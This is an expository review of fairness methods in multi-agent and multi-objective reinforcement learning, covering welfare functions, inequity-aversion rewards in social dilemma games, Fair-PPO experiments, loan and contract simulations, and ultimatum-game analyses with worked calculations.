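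The generalised Gini function, which puts the largest weight on the lowest gain, behaves less smoothly. While the florist is behind, an extra hour for the bakery adds three times the smaller weight and subtracts the larger one. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the bakery still gets all 10 hours, so a designer who chose them as a mild compromise would get the same result as from the plain sum. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both customers gain 7.5. Fixed weights for each customer are cruder still, because the agent gives all the hours to the bakery unless the florist's weight is more than three times the bakery's, and then it gives them all to the florist.

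### Why an hourly reward doesn't work

Adding up a reward for each action works when the welfare function is a sum. The designer can give a reward of 3 for an hour at the bakery and 1 for an hour at the florist, and the rewards add up to the right total. But the agent serves only one customer in any hour, so the product of the customers' gains for that hour is always zero. An agent rewarded with the hourly product would receive zero under every schedule and could not learn which schedule is fairer.

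The value of an hour also depends on the gains so far. Suppose one hour is left, and the bakery has gained 15 and the florist 4. Giving the hour to the florist brings the product of their gains to 75, against 72 for the bakery. If the gains so far are 12 and 5, the bakery should get the hour, again by 75 to 72. A policy based only on how much time is left can't get both cases right. *AETDICE* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with several objectives, explains more generally that when welfare depends on the total gains in each run, the best action depends on the rewards accumulated so far as well as the current state.

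One remedy is to include the running totals in the state and reward the agent for the change in their product after each hour. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final product. However, a Q-learning agent would then need 55 rows in its table instead of 10, and the number grows quickly with more customers or longer tasks.

When a policy is random, how fair it looks can depend on whether welfare is calculated before or after averaging. Suppose the agent tosses a coin each morning and spends the whole day with the winner. The bakery gains 15 a day on average and the florist 5, so the product of the averages is 75, the same as for an even split of the hours. But each day one of them gets nothing, so the average of the daily products is zero. As with turn-taking, this may be acceptable only if the same two customers keep coming back. In a two-step example in *AETDICE*, the best policy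 for the welfare of average gains is random, while the best policy for average welfare takes an action that no fixed weighting of the objectives would choose.

Fan, Tian and Peng (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, studied the harder objective of maximising average welfare over runs. They proved that even approximating the highest expected Nash welfare is computationally intractable, including in problems small enough for a table of values. Their version of Q-learning applies the welfare function during its updates and can choose different actions in the same state at different times. In their experiments, it did better than fixed weights or policies that always act the same way in a given state. They also proved that it converges, though presumably not always to the best policy, given the intractability result.

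### When fairness is free

The price of fairness in the example depends on how unequal the customers are. If the bakery gains k per hour instead of 3, the highest possible total is 10k. The Nash product keeps (k + 1)/(2k) of it, and the worst-off rule keeps 2/(k + 1):

| Bakery's gain per hour | Share of the total kept by the Nash product | Share kept by the worst-off rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
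| 3 | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | 56% | 20% |

With two customers, the Nash product never loses more than half of the maximum total reward, because it always gives the more productive customer half of the hours. With ten customers, it could lose up to nine tenths. The worst-off rule can lose nearly all of it even with two customers, since a very unproductive customer can take up nearly all of the agent's time.

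When both customers gain 1 per hour, every division of the 10 hours gives a total of 10. An equal split doesn't lower the total, but it doesn't raise it either, so an agent trained on the total could settle on (10, 0) as easily as (5, 5).

Spare capacity also removes the conflict. If the bakery has only four hours of work and the florist five, the agent can finish both jobs with an hour to spare, and taking time from the bakery wouldn't help the florist. Some joint tasks remove the conflict too. Suppose the two customers sell wedding packages of one cake and one bouquet, and an hour of help produces either three cakes or one bouquet. They sell the most packages when the bakery gets 2.5 hours and the florist 7.5, so maximising total sales also means helping both. Whether they benefit equally still depends on how they divide the money.

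### Teams in which one agent makes the captures

One agent can get most of the credit even when its team needs every member. Grupen, Selman and Lee (2022), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Fairness and Equivariant Policies*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader that steered away from them. Over 125,000 games, they lowered the pursuers' speed from 1.2 to 0.4, while the evader moved at 1.0. They treated speed as a measure of skill, because a pursuer that is no faster than the evader needs help to catch it.

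The researchers first compared two rewards. When only the pursuer that made the capture got the reward, the pursuers didn't learn to cooperate, and their success rate fell quickly once they lost their speed advantage. When every pursuer got the full reward for any capture, they kept up their performance even at half the evader's speed. But one pursuer made most of the captures while the other two herded the evader towards it. The pursuers developed these roles during training without being assigned them.

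It isn't clear that the two helpers were treated unfairly, since all three agents received the same reward. Grupen and colleagues measured fairness by who made the captures, so the result matters only if a capture has some value beyond the shared reward, such as credit or experience. They used the mutual information between each pursuer's identity and its captures, which is zero when knowing a pursuer's identity doesn't help predict how many captures it makes. It is also zero when nobody catches anything, and the researchers acknowledge that ordinary teams looked fairer at low speeds partly because they made fewer captures.

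Their first remedy, Fair-E, gives all the pursuers the same policy. If two of them swap places, they also swap actions, so a pursuer's behaviour depends on its position, not its identity. Grupen and colleagues proved that this makes the distribution of captures independent of identity, as long as the pursuers are identical and each is equally likely to start in any position. At a speed of 1.0, captures were spread evenly. Below about 0.9, however, the success rate fell much faster than for ordinary teams, because pursuers with the same policy couldn't specialise.

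A softer version, Fair-ER, lets each pursuer keep its own policy but penalises it for moving in a different direction from its teammates. The penalty for each teammate is

1 − cos(angle between the two headings)

The penalty is 0 when two pursuers move in the same direction, 0.5 when their directions differ by 60 degrees, and 2 when they move in opposite directions. A weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. With weights between 0.1 and 0.5, teams maintained their success rate at speeds as low as 0.7 by giving up a little fairness. With a weight of 1, they could do worse than teams with a single policy.

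Overall, fairness reduced the total reward little or not at all down to a pursuer speed of 0.8, and increasingly below that. This fits the earlier example. Fast pursuers can more easily take each other's place, so sharing the captures doesn't reduce the total. Slow pursuers have to surround the evader from different sides, which the penalty on different headings discourages.

But the large drop in success rate at low speeds may be due to the remedies. Because the pursuers are identical, the team could draw lots before each game to decide who plays which role. Each pursuer would then expect a third of the captures, and drawing lots wouldn't change the success rate at any speed. The main experiments didn't include this option, so they show how much the success rate falls when specialisation is prevented, and fairness may not require that loss.

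### Penalising gaps between groups

Drawing lots is less useful when some agents are slower than others. La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, added a penalty for unequal treatment to a standard policy-gradient method. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how much each update can change the policy, as GRPO does. Their version, Fair-PPO, subtracts λ times this penalty from PPO's usual objective:

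a × |gap in past rewards| + b × |gap in expected future rewards|

The past gap is the difference between two groups' average total rewards in the latest episode. The future gap is the difference between their predicted average rewards, which come from the value function, a part of the network that predicts how much reward each agent will collect from the current state onwards. If one group has averaged 60 points and the other 40, and the network predicts 25 and 15 more, the gaps are 20 and 10. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, the penalty is 12.5. In the experiments, the researchers first put both gaps on a common scale. They added the future term because past rewards alone can be a poor guide early in training or when luck plays a large part.

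The penalty can use any of the three criteria from the group's 2024 paper: demographic parity between whole groups, conditional statistical parity within subgroups, or counterfactual fairness for each agent. All three now use absolute values, so opposite gaps in two subgroups no longer cancel as they could in the 2024 measure. Such gaps can still cancel under demographic parity, because it compares averages over whole groups.

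The first test was Allelopathic Harvest, a game where some agents prefer red berries and others blue. Agents can eat berries, ripen bushes, change a bush's colour or block their rivals, and each colour spreads faster when it is already common. The protected attribute is speed, and half of the agents on each side can move only every second turn. The researchers trained one model for the slow agents and another for the rest. They tested all 25 combinations of five values from 0 to 1 for a and b, including ordinary PPO, where both are zero.

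La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had reported detailed results for this game in an earlier version of the paper. The penalty cut the demographic gap by up to 50 to 60 per cent, but both groups lost about half of their rewards. These were some of the fairest settings under each criterion:

| Criterion | a | b | Change in fast agents' reward | Change in slow agents' reward | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
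| Demographic parity | 0 | 0.25 | −56% | −53% | 0.23 |
| Demographic parity | 0.25 | 0.25 | −45% | −44% | 0.29 |
| Conditional parity | 0.75 | 0.25 | −57% | −54% | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Conditional parity | 1 | 1 | −47% | −46% | 0.17 and 0.19 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 1 | 1 | −38% | −42% | 0.25 |
| Counterfactual fairness | 0 | 0.75 | +5% | +18% | 0.41 |

La Malfa and colleagues interpret the similar losses as a shared sacrifice, but much of the gap may have closed because all the agents earned less. If fast agents earn 100 and slow ones 80, halving both rewards also halves the measured gap, from 20 to 10. The slow agents have then lost 40 points and still earn 20 per cent less than the fast ones. The 2026 version finds that Fair-PPO doesn't make overall inequality worse, as measured by the Gini coefficient. That could be true even if every agent earned less, because the Gini doesn't change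 when all rewards fall by the same proportion.

In the last row of the table, both groups gained and the slow agents gained more, which is more encouraging. But that setting's counterfactual gap was much larger than the best setting's. In the 2025 results, Fair-PPO improved on PPO's counterfactual gap only when a and b were both high, so this setting may not have improved fairness at all.

Stronger penalties did not reliably produce fairer agents. Under demographic parity, the best setting had no penalty on past gaps and only a light one on future gaps. In the 2026 tests, the fairest agents mostly ripened bushes, which helps other agents, while the least fair ones spent more time eating.

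### A hospital that treats fewer patients

The second test, HospitalSim, concerns simulated patients, who don't learn or make decisions. Three agents run a hospital that admits 300 of them during a twelve-hour day. One assigns nurses and robots to escort patients with impaired movement, another sends patients to one of six wards, and the third moves doctors between wards. The penalty applies to the gap between patients with and without an impairment. La Malfa and colleagues trained the agents for 2,000 simulated days and tested them for another 500.

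Fair-PPO was compared with PPO and two other methods, FEN and SOTO. FEN has a controller that switches between a policy for efficiency and others for fairness. SOTO combines a policy that pursues an agent's own reward with one that maximises α-fair welfare.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Gap between groups | Patients sent to the right ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 105.92 | 6.83 | 6.0% |
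| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.25 | 105.74 | 6.98 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.25, b = 0.5 | 105.84 | 6.62 | 6.0% |
| Fair-PPO, a = 0.5, b = 0.25 | 68.69 | 5.31 | 3.8% |
| FEN | 223.17 | 11.76 | 19.7% |
| SOTO | 240.03 | 9.10 | 27.6% |

The fairest setting reduced the gap by 22 per cent but treated 35 per cent fewer patients than PPO. Another setting treated almost as many patients as PPO and reduced the gap by 3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. One other setting was slightly less fair than PPO.

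SOTO's gap is larger than any of the Fair-PPO gaps, but SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as PPO, and a gap can be small because few patients were treated. Relative to the number of patients treated, SOTO has the smallest gap in the table, at 3.8 points per 100 patients, and the fairest Fair-PPO setting has the largest, at 7.7. This correction is rough, because the gap may not grow in proportion to the number of patients. Still, an impaired patient would probably prefer the hospital run by SOTO.

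The PPO baseline also differs between comparisons. PPO treated 105.92 patients a day in this one but only 63.85 in another, where the researchers measured conditional parity by patients' priority. The paper's main text doesn't explain the difference. In the second comparison, the fairest version of Fair-PPO treated 64.15 patients a day, slightly more than PPO. It reduced the gap from 8.10 to 7.44 for low-priority patients and from 5.32 to 5.19 for high-priority ones, but increased it from 5.30 to 5.39 for medium-priority ones. If PPO's result can vary by more than 40 patients a day, the drop from 105.92 to 68.69 may have little to do with fairness.

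PPO was also not close to the best possible policy for the hospital, since it sent 56 per cent of patients to the wrong ward. A price of fairness measured against a poorly trained agent can be too high or too low, and it can even be negative. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a negative price in a game where an agent harvests four kinds of crops that grow back. Fairness here means balance between the crops, so no person gains or loses. The researchers trained agents with PPO and two other standard algorithms, then steered their choices towards the generalised Gini function without retraining them. The steered agents harvested the crops more evenly than the originals and collected more in total, so the originals must have fallen short of the highest possible total. PPO trained on the generalised Gini function from the start was the most balanced,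 but it had the lowest total reward.

### When the price falls on the decision-maker

An older loan simulation avoids the problem of poor training because Blandin and Kash (2022) could calculate the best policy for each objective exactly. *Fairness Over Utilities Via Multi-Objective Rewards* models a lender with limited cash and borrowers from two groups. Repaying a loan can raise a borrower's credit score, but it is less likely to do so for the disadvantaged group.

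| What the lender maximises | Lender's profit | Disadvantaged group's score | Advantaged group's score | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 0.937 | 0.648 | 0.745 | 0.097 |
| Profit, with similar approval rates for qualified borrowers | 0.860 | 0.531 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| Profit and borrowers' scores | 0.625 | 0.883 | 0.782 | 0.101 |
| Profit, borrowers' scores and equal scores | 0.278 | 0.906 | 0.839 | 0.067 |

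Requiring the lender to approve both groups at similar rates left both with lower scores than pure profit-seeking did, and nearly doubled the gap between them. The rule made the lender's decisions more equal, but the same decision affected the two groups differently.

Adding the borrowers' credit scores to the reward raised both groups' scores. Adding equality as well produced the smallest gap without lowering either group's score. With both terms, the lender lost 70 per cent of its original profit. About half of that loss came from the equality term, which reduced the gap only from 0.101 to 0.067. Whether the loss is too large depends on how much a point of profit is worth compared with a point of credit score, which the simulation can't determine.

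### Contracts that share the proceeds

Fairness can also raise the total reward when the decision-maker would otherwise take too much for itself. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) studies a principal that offers two agents a share of the points they earn and keeps the rest. The agents race to collect coins on a 3 × 3 board. An agent earns 1 point for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. These values are multiplied by 1.25 for the more skilled agent and 0.75 for the less skilled one. An agent loses 0.01 points each time it moves, and if it rejects the contract it stays still for that turn.

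The principal has to offer both agents the same share and doesn't know how skilled they are. It can, however, change the share as the board changes, so it could offer more when the weaker agent is closer to the coin. The researchers tested several rewards for the principal:

- The greedy principal maximises only what it keeps.
- The welfare principal also gets λ times the agents' combined output.
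- The fair principal instead loses λ times the variance of the wealth that it and the two agents have accumulated.

They also tested a fixed contract that always gives the agents two thirds. The table shows averages over three training runs. The equality score is one minus the Gini coefficient.

| Principal | Total wealth | Equality | Poorest party's wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.6 | 0.64 | −0.3 |
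| Welfare, λ = 12 | 44.3 | 0.87 | 7.5 |
| Fixed two-thirds share | 44.9 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| Fair, λ = 1 | 45.3 | 0.99 | 14.7 |

The greedy principal offered so little that the agents had hardly any reason to collect coins, and the total collapsed. Refusals created the same kind of pressure in the ultimatum game, but here the principal didn't learn to offer enough. Tłuczek and colleagues gave the principal a lower learning rate because a principal that learns faster than its agents can cut their share before they learn to reject bad offers.

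The totals under the welfare and fair principals differed by no more than the variation between runs, but the poorest party had almost twice as much under the fair principal. Rewarding combined output was enough to get the coins collected, but it did little to control who kept the proceeds. The fixed contract, which involved no learning by the principal, did nearly as well as the fair principal on everything except the poorest party's wealth.

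These results come from two agents on a tiny board, and the equality score counts the principal as a third party entitled to an equal share, although it collects no coins. Without a principal, the two agents produced a total of 45.7 and the poorer one ended up with 18.3, more than the 15 or so that each agent got under the fair principal.

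## What happens when an agent's reward includes a concern for equality?

A welfare function scores a whole group with one number. A designer can instead give each agent its own reward and reduce that reward when the agent has more or less than the others. Researchers have mostly tested this idea in sequential social dilemmas, games in which each agent gains by cheating but the whole group does badly if everyone cheats. Agents in these games move around a small map and have to learn how to cooperate as well as whether to, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperating is a single move.

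Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, define such a dilemma by three conditions:

- Each agent does better when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.
- A cooperator does better when the others cooperate than when they all defect.
- Defecting pays better than cooperating when few others cooperate, when many do, or in both cases.

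If defecting is more rewarding than cooperating when few others cooperate, the motive is fear of being exploited, and if it is more rewarding when many do, the motive is greed. In the two games that Hughes and colleagues studied, defecting is also the best choice in the short run, but it does harm later.

In Cleanup, five agents collect apples worth 1 point each. Apples grow only while the agents keep a river clear of waste. Cleaning earns nothing and takes agents away from the orchard, so a free rider stays with the apples. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. The chance of regrowth is 5 per cent with at least three apples nearby, 0.5 per cent with one and zero with none, so greedy picking can strip an area permanently. Agents in both games can also fine each other, which takes 1 point from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from the target. Ordinary self-interested agents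 did badly in both games.

### Separate penalties for having less and having more

To change this, Hughes and colleagues borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain how people behave in bargaining experiments. It is called inequity aversion. For N agents with rewards x₁ to x_N, agent i's utility is

uᵢ = xᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

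α weights the penalty for having less than others, and β weights the penalty for having more. Hughes and colleagues loosely compare these penalties to envy and guilt, and got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those weights, three agents with rewards of 6, 3 and 3 have utilities of 5.85, −4.5 and −4.5.

The formula was designed for games with a single round. In a longer game, two agents might eat the same number of apples but at different moments, and a comparison at each step would penalise both of them every time. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which are running totals that fade:

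eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

The discount factor γ multiplied by a second setting, λ, determines how quickly old rewards fade. If γλ is 0.9, an apple counts as 1 when the agent eats it, 0.9 a step later and about 0.12 after 20 steps. Every agent can see everyone's smoothed reward.

The weight on having more than others, β, can be too large. De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, point out that in a single round an agent with β above 1 would "burn" some of its own payoff to reduce inequality. With two agents, giving is worthwhile when β is above 0.5, because handing over 1 point closes the gap by 2. Smoothing makes both limits much lower. With γλ at 0.9, an apple adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 in total, to the gaps the agent is penalised for. Ignoring discounting, an agent that is ahead of everyone loses 10β for each apple it eats, so if β is above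 0.1, it does better to leave the apple, even when nobody else can reach it.

### Restraint in one game, fines in the other

Hughes and colleagues tested each penalty separately. In Cleanup, the penalty for having more than others solved the dilemma. In groups of five agents with this penalty, two agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group collected far more apples. The penalty for having less than others did not have this effect.

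In Harvest, by contrast, the penalty for having less helped a lot, while the penalty for having more helped only slightly. One agent penalized for having less was enough to keep the other four from stripping the orchard.

The two penalties work differently. An agent penalised for being ahead gains less from defecting. In Cleanup, a free rider in the orchard soon gets ahead, and the quickest way to reduce its penalty is to clean, which makes more apples grow for the others. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) gives a similar account, in which aversion to being ahead makes an agent share the work that benefits everyone.

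An agent that is penalised for being behind has a reason to fine whoever is ahead. Suppose that, in a group of five, one agent is 10 points behind another and level with the rest. If the penalty's weight is α = 5, the agent loses 5/4 × 10 = 12.5 points at every step. It loses 1 point by issuing a fine, but the fine puts the other agent well behind and so removes the penalty. In Harvest, the agents that are ahead tend to be those picking too many apples, so the fines discourage overharvesting. But fining a free rider in Cleanup doesn't make cleaning more rewarding.

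Both mechanisms depend on timing. A self-interested agent has trouble learning that picking an apple now leads to an empty orchard hundreds of steps later, but the penalties arrive almost immediately. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared.

The group lost a huge amount of reward to fines to achieve the improvement in Harvest. In Cleanup, the group avoided that loss, but only when most of its agents had the penalty for being ahead, because free riders can exploit agents with that penalty.

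Simpler games, with no dilemma to solve, show what behaviour each penalty encourages. Hughes and colleagues put two agents in separate rooms, with a button that moved all of one agent's remaining apples to the other room. This is a version of the dictator game, in which a self-interested agent never gives anything away. Agents penalised for being ahead pressed the button, although it could only reduce their own apples. In another game, the button destroyed the remaining apples of a richer neighbour. Agents penalised for being behind pressed it, which narrowed the gap but gained them no apples.

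### When the agents have unequal opportunities

In the original Cleanup and Harvest, all the agents are alike, so an agent that is ahead has probably taken more or worked less. That inference fails when some agents earn more from the same behaviour. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın et al., 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to his sentence whatever happens. If he betrays a loyal partner, he serves five years and the partner three, so he looks like the victim even though he defected.

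Demir and colleagues found that two reward terms meant to encourage cooperation rewarded other behaviour instead. They tested both in a version of Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 points per apple and five earning 1.5. Instead of fining each other, agents could use a beam to remove a rival for 25 steps. With inequity aversion, the low earners' penalties were so high that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. The second term, social value orientation, penalises an agent when the ratio between its own reward and the others' average departs from a target, here an equal ratio. With that term, the low earners aimed their beams at the high earners.

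Their remedy has three parts. They measure each agent's smoothed reward against the agent's own range:

ê = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

An agent at 2 in a range of 0 to 4 and an agent at 6 in a range of 0 to 12 both score 0.5, so neither is penalised. Agents whose actions have more effect on others can also have a larger penalty weight. Agents no longer see everyone's results. Each one knows how its visible neighbours are doing, and those neighbours pass on older information about the rest.

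With all three changes, both kinds of agent in Harvest actively collected apples, and the low earners stopped targeting the high earners. In a second game, two agents collect coins, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses points. With the revised inequity aversion, both agents learned to take only coins of their own colour, and did so faster than with the original method.

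However, the rescaling can hide unfairness. An agent's range depends on what it has earned so far. If its rivals have kept it away from the good apples throughout, its best result will be low, and it can score 1 while earning very little. The formula can't distinguish between an agent that earns less because each apple is worth less to it and one that earns less because other agents block it. The designer also has to choose the extra weights by hand, which requires a judgement about who owes more to the group.

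### Combining fairness with altruism

Inequity aversion is about gaps, so it doesn't directly reward an agent for making others better off. An altruistic reward does, by adding a share of the others' rewards to the agent's own. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, combined the two ideas. For two agents, the utility is

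u = [α × own^ρ + (1 − α) × other^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In this formula, α measures selfishness and the exponent ρ controls the concern for equality. At ρ = 1 the utility is a weighted sum of the two rewards, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity the utility approaches the smaller one. The paper describes ρ = 0 as no concern for inequality, but under its own formula that case is ρ = 1. The method applies the formula to the rewards each agent collects from the current step onwards, whereas smoothed rewards are calculated from past rewards.

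Wei and colleagues tested it in a two-agent version of Cleanup where cleaning attempts failed half the time. They set α to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2, and ran each method ten times.

| Reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Combined reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |
| Average of both rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Altruism and fairness | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |

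When each agent received the average of both rewards, one always cleaned and the other always ate, so the split was as lopsided as those in the previous section. Inequity aversion made the rewards more equal, mainly because the free rider left some apples for the cleaner, but it didn't lead to more cleaning.

The chosen weights make the agents unusually generous. With α = 0.3, an agent gives the other's reward more than twice the weight of its own. Under the formula, it values a split of 2 for itself and 10 for the other at 6.5, but an even split of 6 each at 6. Each agent would rather be the poorer one, which helps explain why both learned to clean.

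Wei and colleagues also varied altruism and the concern for equality separately. Stronger altruism increased the total amount of cleaning, though the most extreme setting made both the work and the rewards very unequal. A stronger concern for equality made the cleaning more evenly shared without changing the total much. In Harvest, altruism kept two agents from overpicking, while the concern for equality had little effect in a group of five unless it was extreme. Of the four rewards compared in Harvest with two agents, the purely selfish one produced the highest equality score, 0.99 out of 1, because both agents stripped the orchard at the same rate. Agents with the combined reward scored 0.96 and collected almost 50 per cent more.

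In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) had each agent maximise the logarithm of its own expected reward, plus the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected rewards multiplied by a weight from 0 to 1. At a weight of 1, every agent maximises the Nash product, which is the product of all the agents' expected rewards. In a version of Cleanup with seven agents, these agents ate about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents that maximised the plain sum of rewards. Only two of the agents maximising the plain sum learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8.

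The agents trained to maximize the sum of rewards achieved a smaller sum, so they had evidently not found the best policy for their objective. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning was harder because each agent was rewarded for apples that others had picked, which had little to do with its own actions. Their logarithmic method reduces the influence of those rewards. A weight of 0.7 worked better than full altruism, probably for the same reason, so part of the advantage comes from easier learning rather than from fairness itself.

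Logarithms also make the result depend on where zero is. In the prisoner's dilemma, Xu and colleagues show that mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once the weight on the other player reaches

log(T/R) / log(R/S)

where T is the payoff for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation and S for the victim. The merchants' payoffs of 5, 3 and 0 don't fit, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Adding 1 point to every payoff gives a threshold of 0.29, while adding 10 gives 0.55. The dilemma is the same in each case, but the agents need almost twice as much altruism to cooperate. Fines would also be a problem, because they can make an agent's total negative.

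### A reward that needs no information about others

All of these methods compare agents' rewards, which may be private. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, use only the agent's own recent rewards. The more it has collected lately, the less another success is worth:

adjusted reward = reward × F(own rewards over the last W steps)

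They recommend a step function, where F is 1 until the recent total passes a limit and 0 after that. With a limit of 3 and a window of five steps, an agent that has just eaten four apples gets no reward for a fifth.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on a 5 × 5 board, where a fast agent could move twice as often as a slow one. The fast agent took most of the apples without the adjustment. Adding it gave the slow agent noticeably more, but the fast agent still got the larger share. Sun and colleagues intended this, since they didn't think agents with different abilities should end up equal.

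The method is simple but crude. When apples were scarce, which is when a slow agent most needs help, the fast agent rarely ate enough in a short time to reach the limit, so it kept taking most of them. The total number of apples eaten also tends to fall, because new apples appear only after agents eat the old ones. Since the reward doesn't depend on other agents, an agent that has reached its limit has no reason to take another apple, even if it is alone on the board and the apple will go to waste.

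### An ultimatum game with two objectives

In the experiments so far, agents with a concern for equality also had to deal with problems of navigation, timing and exploration. The ultimatum game removes most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues gave both players a payoff and a separate reward for fairness, then varied the balance between the two. The game and learning settings were the same as in their earlier study of purely self-interested players, except that the roles were always fixed. Offers and acceptance thresholds could be 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8.

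Each player had two Q-tables. One estimated future payoffs, and the other estimated future fairness rewards. The fairness reward was r for both players if their payoffs in that round were equal, and zero otherwise. To choose an action, a player combined the two entries:

Q = (1 − ω) × payoff entry + ω × fairness entry

The weight ω runs from 0 to 1. At ω = 0 the players are purely self-interested, and at ω = 1 they ignore money. The paper's text once describes ω = 1 as the self-interested case, which contradicts this equation.

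As expected, proposers offered half about 85 per cent of the time when fairness had little weight, and nearly 100 per cent of the time as ω or r increased. More surprisingly, responders first demanded half more often as ω rose from zero, then most switched to accepting 0.3 at moderate values, and at high values they went back to demanding half. When ω was close to 1, they chose all three thresholds, including 0.8, about equally often. With a larger r, these changes occurred at lower values of ω.

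Zhang and colleagues describe the responders at moderate ω as "forgiving". They looked at the Q-tables and attribute the reversal to competition between the two objectives, but they don't derive where it should occur. A calculation for a single round gives a rough answer. If the responder accepts 0.3, the proposer keeps 0.7 and earns no fairness reward, which is worth 0.7(1 − ω). An even split is worth 0.5(1 − ω) + ωr. The even split is better for the proposer when

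ω > 0.2 / (0.2 + r)

For the responder, accepting 0.3 is worth 0.3(1 − ω). Refusing it leaves both players with nothing, and since nothing equals nothing, both earn the fairness reward. Refusal is therefore worth ωr, and it is better than accepting when

ω > 0.3 / (0.3 + r)

At r = 0.2, the thresholds are 0.5 for the proposer and 0.6 for the responder. Zhang and colleagues looked closely at three values of ω for this r, and the one-round values are:

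| ω | Proposer: low offer accepted | Proposer: even split | Responder: accept 0.3 | Responder: refuse 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

At ω = 0.2, a proposer still gains from a low offer if the responder accepts it. Refusing a low offer costs the responder money in that round but can teach the proposer to offer more, so demanding half is worthwhile in the long run, as it was for purely self-interested players.

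At ω = 0.5, the proposer has nothing to gain from a low offer, and even a small risk of refusal makes offering half the better choice. A responder that is always offered half gets the same result whether its threshold is 0.3 or 0.5. The threshold matters only when the proposer makes a low offer through random exploration, which happens about once in 300 rounds if it explores once in 100 rounds and has three possible offers. Accepting that offer is worth 0.15 and refusing it 0.10. Because the proposer already offers half, refusing would not teach it to offer more, so the responder learns the low threshold.

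At ω = 0.8, the proposer still offers half, but refusing an accidental low offer now gives the responder more reward than accepting it, so the responder goes back to demanding half. In all three cases, the calculation matches what the simulated players did.

The one-round threshold is only a guide because it ignores later rounds. The risk of future refusals led proposers to prefer even splits from about ω = 0.3, well below that threshold. The learning rule is another complication because it updates each table as if the player will later do whatever is best for that table's objective alone.

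### Equality earned by destroying value

Rewarding failed deals as fair is a flaw in the design. At ω = 1, where only fairness counts, a failed deal earns the same reward as an even split, so responders were as likely to demand 0.8 as any other amount. Since proposers offered half, roughly a third of the deals would fail, and the players would lose a third of the money while earning a perfect fairness score.

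When ω is below 1, a failed deal is never better for the responder than an even split, because the even split also pays money. But a failed deal can be better than an uneven split. Suppose a proposer cannot offer more than 0.3. A responder with ω = 0.8 and r = 0.2 would refuse every offer, because refusing gives it a reward of 0.16 and accepting 0.3 gives it only 0.06. Neither player would get any money in any round. A person in the responder's place might well prefer to take the 0.3.

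The same flaw may also make the fairness reward effective. Zhang and colleagues also gave the reward to the responder alone, in the version where the proposer remembers only its own last offer. Purely self-interested players settle on low offers in this version, but as ω and r rose for the responder, both players moved to even splits. The proposer received no fairness reward, so it must have changed because the responder refused low offers. Once ω is high enough, the responder gains from each refusal without waiting for a better offer, so its threat to refuse is reliable.

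Measures of fairness, like rewards, can score bad outcomes well. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) analyses 12,000 pairs of language-model agents playing a game with the same payoffs for both sides. When both agents defect, they get equally little, so equality was high among both the pairs that did worst and the pairs that did best. It was lowest among the pairs in between, where one agent exploited the other. Nearly a third of the pairs had no gap between the two agents' payoffs. A designer who rewarded agents for a small gap could therefore get mutual defection as easily as cooperation.

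### Rewards that don't pay for a failed deal

*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats efficiency as part of fairness, alongside equal treatment and a preference for transfers from richer to poorer. Without efficiency, giving everyone nothing would be as good as giving everyone 100. Several changes to the ultimatum game would add this condition or come close to it. The table shows how they score the responder's options:

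| Rule | Accept 0.3 | Refuse | Accept 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fairness reward, ω = 0.8, r = 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| Same, but only for completed deals | 0.06 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Inequity aversion, α = 1 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Product of the two payoffs | 0.21 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Smaller of the two payoffs | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |

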